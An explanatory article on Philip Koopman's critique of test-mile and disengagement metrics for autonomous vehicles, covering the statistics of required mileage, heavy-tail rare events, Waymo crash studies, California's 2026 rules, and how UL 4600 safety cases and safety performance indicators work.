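# Philip Koopman on safety cases, miles-driven metrics and UL 4600, with the lessons for frontier AI

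## Why disengagements and test miles are weak evidence of safety

Philip Koopman is an American engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars. He originated UL 4600, the US standard, first published in April 2020, for what the safety case of an autonomous vehicle must cover. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman favours such arguments because he thinks the numbers companies usually offer instead, miles driven and "disengagements", cannot show that a car is safe. He objects partly on statistical grounds and partly because of how people behave when the public judges them by a number. The same problem of justifying trust in a machine before it has a long record arises with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

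In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) to a House subcommittee, Koopman says that he served as a US Navy submarine officer, worked in industry, and then spent more than 25 years on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University. He started there on NavLab, soon after the project's car drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995, 98% of it with hands off the wheel. He estimates that the industry has since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2%. WGBH's short biography, *Philip Koopman*, now lists him as faculty emeritus and a consultant.

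He has also had a business interest in the subject. The Org's *Phil Koopman* describes him as co-founder of Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles and validating their safety. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to a talk that the company's chief executive, Mike Wagner, gave at an Underwriters Laboratories event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) named Koopman, "of Edge Case Research", as its partner in driving the work. A panel of 31 experts voted on the text, but a firm that sells safety validation helped to write a standard that creates demand for that service. This interest doesn't affect the arithmetic below, which anyone can redo, but it matters more when Koopman recommends what to use instead.

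The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. Most such systems work only within an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and times for which the developer designed them, such as certain districts of one city when it isn't snowing. During testing, a human safety driver usually sits ready to take over. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to that human, whether a fault forced it or the driver acted as a precaution. For years California required every company testing on its roads to report its disengagements annually, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies.

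### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatality in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatality is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a tester needs n fatality-free miles, where n is large enough that a car with rate r would drive that far without a fatality only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/r.

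The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock give in *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND report that made this argument famous. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode.

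The formula can also be run backwards to find the chance of covering a given distance without a death. In slides for San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) listed "We have 5 MILLION miles of testing" among the industry's overstated claims, and answered that proof of saving lives takes more than 100 million. A car as deadly as the average American driver would have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without a death, and a car ten times as deadly would still have a 58% chance. So even if the five million figure is accurate and nobody died, the testing hardly shows which of the two cars it was.

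Koopman's figure of 100 million miles is itself low, since driving that far without a death gives only about 66% confidence of matching the average driver. He has at other times called for far more. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) write that ten million test miles without a substantive incident would be a hundred times too few. The zero-failure formula puts the shortfall closer to 27-fold, so they presumably had a stricter test in mind, one that allows for some deaths during the test miles.

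People often quote a larger number from the RAND report, 8.8 billion miles, as though it answered the same question. It is the distance needed to *estimate* a death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The relative error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x; set that equal to 0.2 and x comes to 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people died. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock work out all of these distances for injuries and crashes too:

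| What the miles are meant to show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

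A large commercial fleet can drive the distances in the two right-hand columns, so crash and injury rates become measurable long before death rates do. A low crash rate may not imply a low death rate, particularly if rare kinds of event account for much of the risk.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) correctly objects that the models behind the billion-mile figures use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For example, with one death in the data, the RAND report's Gaussian formula gives about 243 million miles to show a rate below the human one, while the exact answer is about 435 million. The Gaussian figure is even lower than the 275 million miles the exact binomial formula requires with no deaths. But Kalra and Paddock restrict the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures, and their multi-billion-mile examples involve 43 deaths or more.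 The objection also doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Koopman himself has reservations about the RAND figures. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, he called the paper "dated" and listed reasons why such a calculation might not show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Every software update, which he suggests may come weekly, could invalidate the experience gathered before it, as could every change in the environment where the cars operate. The human baseline is hard to pin down because it varies greatly with circumstances, so companies can choose a flattering one. They can count only crashes that were mostly their own car's fault, or compare their record in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. A good average can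 also hide problems such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

RAND's calculation treats the human death rate as a known constant, though RAND acknowledges that it isn't one. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the required mileage.

Another engineer on the list, Derek Jones, thought the calculation was not worth doing if its assumptions fail. He called RAND's figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it depends on a fleet of 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years (Jones, 2025). His arithmetic is right, but a fleet of 100,000 cars is no longer a test programme. The public would share the road with those cars for over a decade before the data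 arrived, and Kalra and Paddock asked what anyone can show *before* release.

Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, agreed with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging car in an unchanging world, but he defended the exercise on other grounds (Strigini, 2025). He finds it useful to check whether a claim would hold under those ideal conditions, because a claim that fails there is overoptimistic anywhere, and companies still make such claims. He and Bev Littlewood had made a similar argument about airliners in 1993, when they found that the hours flown before certification added almost nothing to confidence in an accident rate below one per billion flight hours.

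Strigini objects that the RAND method starts from total ignorance. Engineers already have some confidence in a car before they put it on the road, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which Strigini co-wrote. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that their car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their method then assumes the worst case consistent with that belief, which here is a 10% chance that the car is only just worse than a human.

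The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. For engineers who start out only 10% sure, the odds start at 1 to 9. The clean miles then have to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well over the RAND figure.

So prior evidence can cut the required mileage to a quarter, and its absence can nearly double it. But somebody has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from simple backup systems that use no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by established methods. That seems plausible for some failures but less so for others. A backup that stops the car is little help if no system on board has detected the pedestrian. Anyone who doubts the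 prior can reasonably require the larger mileage, and Strigini concedes that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have before it.

The same paper puts numbers on Koopman's worry about software updates. Suppose the company installs a new version after a car has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, they need about 19 million more clean miles to make the same claim for it, and if they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million. A company that updates its software every week will not drive either distance between releases, so the assurance has to come from the engineers' reasons for being confident in the update.

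### What disengagement counts measure

Deaths are too rare to count during testing, and disengagements seemed like the obvious substitute. They happen more often, California already collected data on them, and the number per mile should fall as the technology matures.

A disengagement count gives the same weight to a software crash at speed and a cautious takeover near a school. Claims Journal (2020) reported that many disengagements occur in congested urban areas and fewer on highways, so a company can also improve its rate by choosing its roads. Koopman notes that a car circling an empty block at four in the morning in fine weather collects many miles, but its developers learn very little. They would learn much more from a drive across Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard, which would make their statistics much worse. A company that extends its operational design domain to include rain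 should expect more disengagements that week, even though it has made progress.

Koopman worries more about the incentives that disengagement counts create than about their noise. Brad Templeton, who took Google's training for safety drivers, explains in *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety* (2018) that Google told its drivers to intervene whenever anything looked dangerous, and later used simulation to work out whether the car would have hit something. A careful company should test this way, but each early intervention counts against it in a public table. Templeton says this pushes companies to discourage the nervousness they should want in their drivers. Koopman imagines a test car about to run a red light late at night with nobody around. The safety driver knows that management is watching the disengagement rate and lets the car run the light, so the rate improves.

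Companies can also filter what they report. In another of Koopman's hypothetical cases, a company counts a takeover only if a later simulation shows that the car would have hit something. Leaving out a predicted miss of ten feet is reasonable, but this rule also leaves out a predicted miss of one inch.

California's figures for 2019 show how little readers could learn from disengagement rates. Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* gives Waymo 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles over 1.45 million miles, and Cruise 0.082 over 831,040 miles. Those rates imply roughly 110 and 68 disengagements, few enough that the difference between the rates could easily be due to chance. Lyft's rate was 38.8 per 1,000 miles, about 500 times higher than either, but it had driven only 42,930 miles, and the rate alone doesn't show whether its cars drove badly or its test drivers were careful.

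Cruise and Waymo led the 2019 table with similar rates, but in October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo went on to expand its commercial service. This is limited evidence against the 2019 rates, since both companies changed their software a great deal in between and the rates may have been accurate for 2019. Still, the table gave no basis for deciding which company to trust to run cars without a driver.

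The companies that led the disengagement rankings disliked the metric too. Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* quotes Waymo as saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Companies have their own reasons to resist public scorekeeping, but these companies had little to gain from criticizing a ranking they led. Zhao and colleagues conclude on statistical grounds that extrapolating a falling trend in disengagements can help a company plan its testing but is unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

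By then the reports also left out much of the driving, because companies had to report test miles but not the miles driven by their commercial services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, reported test mileage in California fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo was moving its cars from testing into paid service.

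### California's rules of April 2026

Koopman had urged California to stop requiring disengagement reports and to ask for data about the safety of road testing instead. The state dropped the reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report a takeover only when the test driver is responding to a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. In principle, this removes the penalty for caution. But someone who works for the company will be the first to decide whether, for example, a car that was about to pass one inch from a pedestrian had malfunctioned.

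The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), adds reports of hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. Koopman had asked Congress for much the same data in 2023.

The rules also require a structured safety case and a minimum test distance. A manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. For heavy vehicles, the figure is 500,000 miles in each phase. The zero-failure calculation requires 275 million miles, which is 5,500 times the 50,000-mile minimum. A car a hundred times as deadly as the average driver would have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. That distance is too short even for ordinary crashes, because showing that a car matches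 the human crash rate takes 1.6 million miles without a crash.

The minimum mileage is almost worthless as a statistical test, and it makes more sense as a check that a company has some experience before it moves to the next phase. Evidence of safety therefore has to come almost entirely from the safety case. The California DMV does not prescribe UL 4600 or any other single standard for the safety case. Manufacturers describe to the DMV how their evidence supports the case, but they do not have to submit all of that evidence.

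## Rare events and the crash record of robotaxis

Koopman's heavy-tail argument of 2018 explains why a car might still have many faults after a lot of test driving, even if engineers fix each one that appears. A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk. The argument applies even to a company that accepts that its test miles prove little about safety but defends them as a way to make the car safer.

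### The heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) asked a NASA workshop to imagine a car that meets a dangerous "surprise" once every million miles. Its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes whatever goes wrong. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car is just as dangerous at the start, but the developer sees only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing those raises the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

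Both results follow from one formula. Suppose surprises of kind i occur at random, at a rate of pᵢ per mile. The chance of driving N miles without meeting that kind is e^(−pᵢN), as in the zero-failure calculation. If the developer perfectly fixes every kind it meets and no others, the expected rate of surprises after N miles is

Σ pᵢ e^(−pᵢN)

With 100 kinds, pᵢN is 10, and the remaining rate is one surprise in 22 billion miles. With 100,000 kinds, pᵢN is 0.01, and 99% of the risk remains. Real roads presumably have both. If half the risk came from each group, the first billion miles would double the interval between surprises to about 2 million miles, and the second billion would lengthen it by only 1%. Koopman calls this a testing ceiling.

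The argument depends on how heavy the tail is, and in 2018 Koopman didn't claim to know. His slide on this has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says only that such a tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. A developer can partly measure the tail from its test log. Both of Koopman's tests would produce about 1,000 surprises, but the first log would show the same 100 kinds repeatedly, while in the second about 990 kinds would appear exactly once. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the miles driven estimates the remaining risk from unseen kinds, a method statisticians call Good–Turing estimation. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one kind, for example whether a cyclist carrying a ladder is the same surprise as a cyclist carrying a surfboard.

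That question also matters for the fixes, because the formula assumes each fix covers only the kind of surprise that prompted it. Machine learning is supposed to cover related kinds too. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 100 families of 1,000, and training on one member of a family fixed the rest, the hard case would turn into the easy one. With 1,000 families of 100, a billion miles would still leave 37% of the risk. So much of the disagreement about heavy tails is about how well the car's software generalises, which mileage alone doesn't show.

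Developers can also simulate rare events rather than wait for them to happen on the road. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, steered a simulator towards dangerous situations and estimated accident probabilities 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. But they sampled from a model of standard traffic behaviour, so their method doesn't overcome Koopman's objection that simulation only tests what somebody has thought of.

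A fix can also fail. If each attempt works with probability q, independently of the others, then pᵢN in the exponent becomes q·pᵢN, as though the developer had driven only a fraction q of the miles. In Koopman's easy case, even if half of all fixes fail, surprises occur only once per 148 million miles after a billion miles of driving, because every kind of surprise recurs and the engineers get several attempts at fixing it. Surprises would be more frequent if some faults remained after every attempt to fix them.

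### Edge cases and remote assistance

The trouble Waymo's cars have with school buses may be one of those stubborn faults. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train the cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from camera input to steering. Such a system can learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but when it learns something bad, engineers may struggle to find the training data that would correct it. He says the question is still open.

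Koopman uses "edge case" for anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it seems to people, so he would call even a stopped school bus one. An edge case can be a new combination of familiar things. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but the car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, and wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it around.

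Under this definition, a company can't excuse an incident as "just an edge case". The definition also makes one of Koopman's claims hard to test. He writes that, unless equipment fails, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. If so, a list of robotaxi mistakes can't show that the tail is heavy, since every mistake would count as an edge case whatever the shape of the distribution. Showing a heavy tail requires checking whether new kinds of mistake keep appearing at the same rate per mile.

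Koopman expects that they will, and that the industry won't solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future. In his view companies have already conceded this by hiring remote assistants, people in an office whom the car contacts when it is unsure what to do. A good assistant can deal with a situation that nobody has seen before, so this remedy doesn't depend on having met each kind of surprise during testing. But to get from one dangerous surprise per million miles to one per 100 million, car and assistant together would have to catch 99% of them. Koopman gives four conditions for that to work:

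- The car has to know when to ask. He considers this far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it wasn't trained for.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit.
- The assistant needs enough time, possibly tens of seconds, and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
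- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car can't catch them. If it asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it will drive through.

Koopman's concern in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is whether a remote assistant's decision can hurt someone, and the traffic-light example suggests that it can. He thinks companies miss this point when they stress, as they often do, that their assistants advise the car and do not drive it.

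In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman says that every tenfold increase in fleet size turns a new batch of rare events into regular problems. His example is a Waymo car that couldn't cope with a road closure caused by a grass fire near San Francisco, so a police officer had to get in and move it. If a million cars did this, it would become a burden on the police. Still, a larger fleet can produce more incidents even when the rate per mile is falling, so an increase in news stories doesn't show that the cars are getting worse. One reader of the essay also objected that Koopman's comparison leaves out the many disruptive things human drivers do that never appear in death statistics.

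### What the crash studies found

If rare surprises made robotaxis more dangerous overall than human drivers, this should by now show up in ordinary crashes and injuries. So far, the data show that Waymo's robotaxis, at least, have lower rates of both than human drivers.

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the sort people report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

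Companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been higher than the human one. But they would have to have wrongly discarded about 139 crashes for the two rates to be equal, and they kept the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate. They also checked their coding against the records, which mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had discarded across all companies. Adding back that share of Waymo's discarded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

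Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers. This figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

Waymo's own published comparison now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and includes Atlanta. The intervals below assume its crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and don't account for error in the human benchmark.

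| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
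| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Waymo raises the human figure for reported injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment the reduction would be about 74%. Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplies, but only a threefold overstatement of it would explain the IIHS result.

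People who think Waymo is plainly safer can therefore point to two studies with different methods that agree on the direction of the difference and roughly on its size. Both count every crash regardless of blame, which Koopman has long asked for. Waymo also doesn't seem to have picked easy streets, at least in San Francisco. Scanlon, Kusano and their Waymo colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after the commercial launch there, the company's cars drove mostly in areas where the human crash risk was more than 30% above the county average.

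David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Waymo goes further and calls its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. That fits the figures for serious injuries, but for injuries of any kind the cars are between five and six times safer.

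### Koopman's objections to the crash record

Koopman has several objections to this evidence. Two of them bear directly on the injury figures.

One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. If crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes, 45% of the crashes with occupied cars hurt someone, against 19% of those with empty cars. If crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 66% below the human rate, instead of 75% by the same count. So the objection is right but explains only a small part of the gap. Waymo adds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags fire have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

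The other objection is that the human baseline includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, as Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. Waymo partly answers the point about old cars by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Nobody has made a similar correction for drunkenness, because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. A sober, attentive driver is certainly safer than average, but would need less than a fifth of the average injury rate to match Waymo's. The objection weakens the claim that Waymo is safer than a careful driver, but has much less effect on the claim that it is safer than the drivers actually on the road.

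Remote staff don't weaken the injury findings, because the crash record covers the cars and their remote assistants together, and passengers get both. But it would be wrong to credit the software alone, and the record doesn't show that the arrangement would still work if a power cut or an earthquake made thousands of cars request help at once.

The objections about software changes and new cities also concern future safety. Waymo pools the miles from many software versions, so its record can't establish that the latest version is safe, but it does provide some evidence about how the company releases software. In 2017, IIHS researchers put the crash rate of Google's early cars 64% below the human rate, and a 2024 study by Waymo put its own 55% below, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates. A good record still can't rule out a single bad update. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking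 the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so one defect could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew the update.

Waymo's results have carried over to a new city, Atlanta, where it reports 87% fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. But none of the five areas gets much snow, and neither study covers freeways, so results from Phoenix would be weak evidence that a company could expand safely into Minneapolis.

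Koopman's objection about deaths is the strongest of the six, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need to drive 300 million miles without a death, which would take about 20 years at that rate. Waymo has grown so fast that it has already driven nearly that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the zero-failure test no longer applies.

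In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, regardless of blame. After about 100 million miles, this gave Waymo 0.47 deaths, with 0.33 from a three-vehicle crash and 0.14 from a seven-vehicle one. He calls this roughly comparable to a human figure of 0.63 to 0.7. But 0.63 is the probability that an average driver would have at least one fatal crash in that distance. He should have used the expected number of deaths, which is 1.2 at the 2024 national rate. The corrected comparison is better for Waymo, but two fatal crashes are too few to show whether it is safer than human drivers.

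The newer data allow a slightly better estimate. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless outstanding police reports add to the count. The human rate in the IIHS study, 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, would imply about six over Waymo's 271 million. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of three or fewer. The figures suggest that Waymo's rate is lower, but they don't rule out rare, deadly events that injury counts haven't picked up.

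### Why fewer injuries may not be enough

If more driving settled the question about deaths in Waymo's favour, its cars would meet the standard of positive risk balance, meaning that an automated vehicle causes no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions. Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, call this standard "necessary but insufficient".

Part of their reason is that risk can shift from one group to another. Koopman's most extreme example is a country in which every car drives itself and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. The injury data show no such shift towards pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, who are both much safer around Waymo's cars. A shift towards smaller groups,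 such as road workers or children getting off a bus, can't be ruled out, because neither study reports on those groups separately.

Koopman and Widen also want computer drivers to avoid driving that would count as negligent if a person did it. A long record of careful driving doesn't legally excuse someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and they see no reason to treat a manufacturer differently. They want crash rates published both with and without regard to fault, so that a company can't use a good average to excuse its own bad driving or leave out crashes in which its car should have got out of the way. One of their hypothetical fleets is never at fault but is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers are. In the IIHS study, by contrast, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

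The obvious objection is that extra conditions lead to more deaths if they keep a safer car off the road. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND study for the view that even a 10% improvement would justify deployment. Koopman says that a car that passes the threshold on average harm shouldn't have to wait for further improvement on that measure. But he treats each criterion as a minimum, so exceeding one can't make up for a failure on another. He would therefore sometimes accept more total deaths to avoid concentrating them on a vulnerable group. He and Widen defend this mostly by predicting what the public will tolerate, which is a weaker argument than showing that the public would be right.

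Their case is easier to accept where a company could fix the problem without taking its cars off the road for long. When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the distance counts as safe mileage and the injury count stays the same, although a human driver could get a ticket for doing this.

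## How a safety case works and what UL 4600 requires

In a safety case, a company might claim that its cars stop for school buses and give its reasons for believing this. If one of its cars then drives past a stopped school bus, the company knows that something in the safety case is wrong, even if nobody got hurt.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement such as "System avoids pedestrians", an example from Koopman's (2021) slides on vehicle safety. The argument for this claim splits it into three smaller ones: the car detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't avoid them. Engineers keep splitting claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test, an analysis or a simulation. The result is a tree with a claim like "the car is acceptably safe in this city" at the top and evidence at the bottom.

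The tree also depends on assumptions, which the engineers take as true without arguing for them. For example, if they tested detection only on people in summer clothes, they are assuming that a winter coat makes no difference.

In a safety case, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list three kinds of gap that can undermine the top claim. The evidence may be weak, an assumption may stop being true once the cars are on the road, or the engineers may have left something out when they split a claim into sub-claims. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice. Koopman's three sub-claims could all be true and backed by excellent evidence, and the car could still hit a child who runs out from behind a van, because none of them covers people the car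 can't yet see.

A test report is one piece of evidence in such a tree. It might show that a camera missed 1% of pedestrians, but whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch, and the argument has to include that reasoning. A safety case gives the reasons for judging a product safe, so a reader can disagree with a particular step, whereas a certificate usually shows only that somebody has approved the product.

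### What UL 4600 requires

When UL 4600 came out, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case." A company can use whatever sensors and software it likes, but it has to follow the standard's rules when it explains why the result is safe.

Most of the document, which ran to 281 pages in 2020, is a checklist. Each numbered clause sets a requirement and lists prompt elements, which are items that anyone writing a safety case must consider. They range from lightning striking a moving car to spotting a black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. The standard grades some prompt elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and marks others as pitfalls, which are known ways of getting the argument wrong.

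A company can leave out items that don't apply to its vehicle. A car without machine learning, for instance, needs no argument about training data. The higher an item's grade, the better the company's reason for omitting it must be. The lists aren't exhaustive, and UL 4600 calls for each team to add whatever else its vehicle and operational design domain require.

The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It excludes most of information security and how well a human driver pays attention or takes back control. It includes infrastructure, services and support processes if the vehicle's safety relies on them, so a robotaxi company whose cars rely on remote assistants must also cover those assistants in its safety case.

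An independent assessor has to check the finished case. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether its parts can be traced to one another. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages hiring an outside firm. The standard's drafters at first called for external assessment, partly for the sake of transparency. The company doesn't have to publish the case or even announce that it conforms to the standard.

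UL, the standard's publisher, says that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk, no benchmark for testing prototypes on the road and no requirements for an ethical decision to release a product. Two companies could therefore both conform while aiming for very different death rates, as long as each argued its case properly. In his slides, Koopman (2024) has since suggested that a system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets every one of a "comprehensive set of safety constraints". This definition would narrow companies' freedom a little, though somebody would still have to choose the constraints. It fits his view that a good average safety record shouldn't make up for negligent driving.

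The first edition of UL 4600 dates from April 2020. UL published the second on March 15, 2022, with revised requirements for the safety case, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. The third followed in March 2023 and added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Koopman had expected an update every year or two, but standards catalogues listed no newer edition in the summer of 2026.

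### Safety performance indicators

Some of a company's safety case will probably turn out to be wrong on real roads, however carefully the company writes it. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, each with a measurement, a threshold and a link to a claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to find out why. Koopman explains in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that a measurement needs both a threshold and a claim to qualify. For example, how smoothly a car takes corners is an ordinary performance figure unless a safety claim depends on it.

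Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If the fleet has driven 10 million kilometres and its true rate is exactly on budget, there is about a 10% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident is weak evidence that the fleet is over budget. The chance of two or more is under 0.5%, so a second would be strong evidence that the claim to be within budget is false.

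Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they reveal a problem only after it has done harm. UL 4600 also requires companies to use leading indicators, such as how often one sensor misses a pedestrian whom the others detect. Data on these accumulate much faster than data on deaths, which partly avoids the need to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Leading indicators help only if they predict harm, so the standard highly recommends comparing their predictions with what later happens.

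Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, point out that an indicator can look fine while its claim is false. A large safety case also has too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late to act on. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, which is sensible but depends on a crash happening first. If none of the lower-level indicators gave a warning before the crash, the company knows it has been measuring the wrong things.

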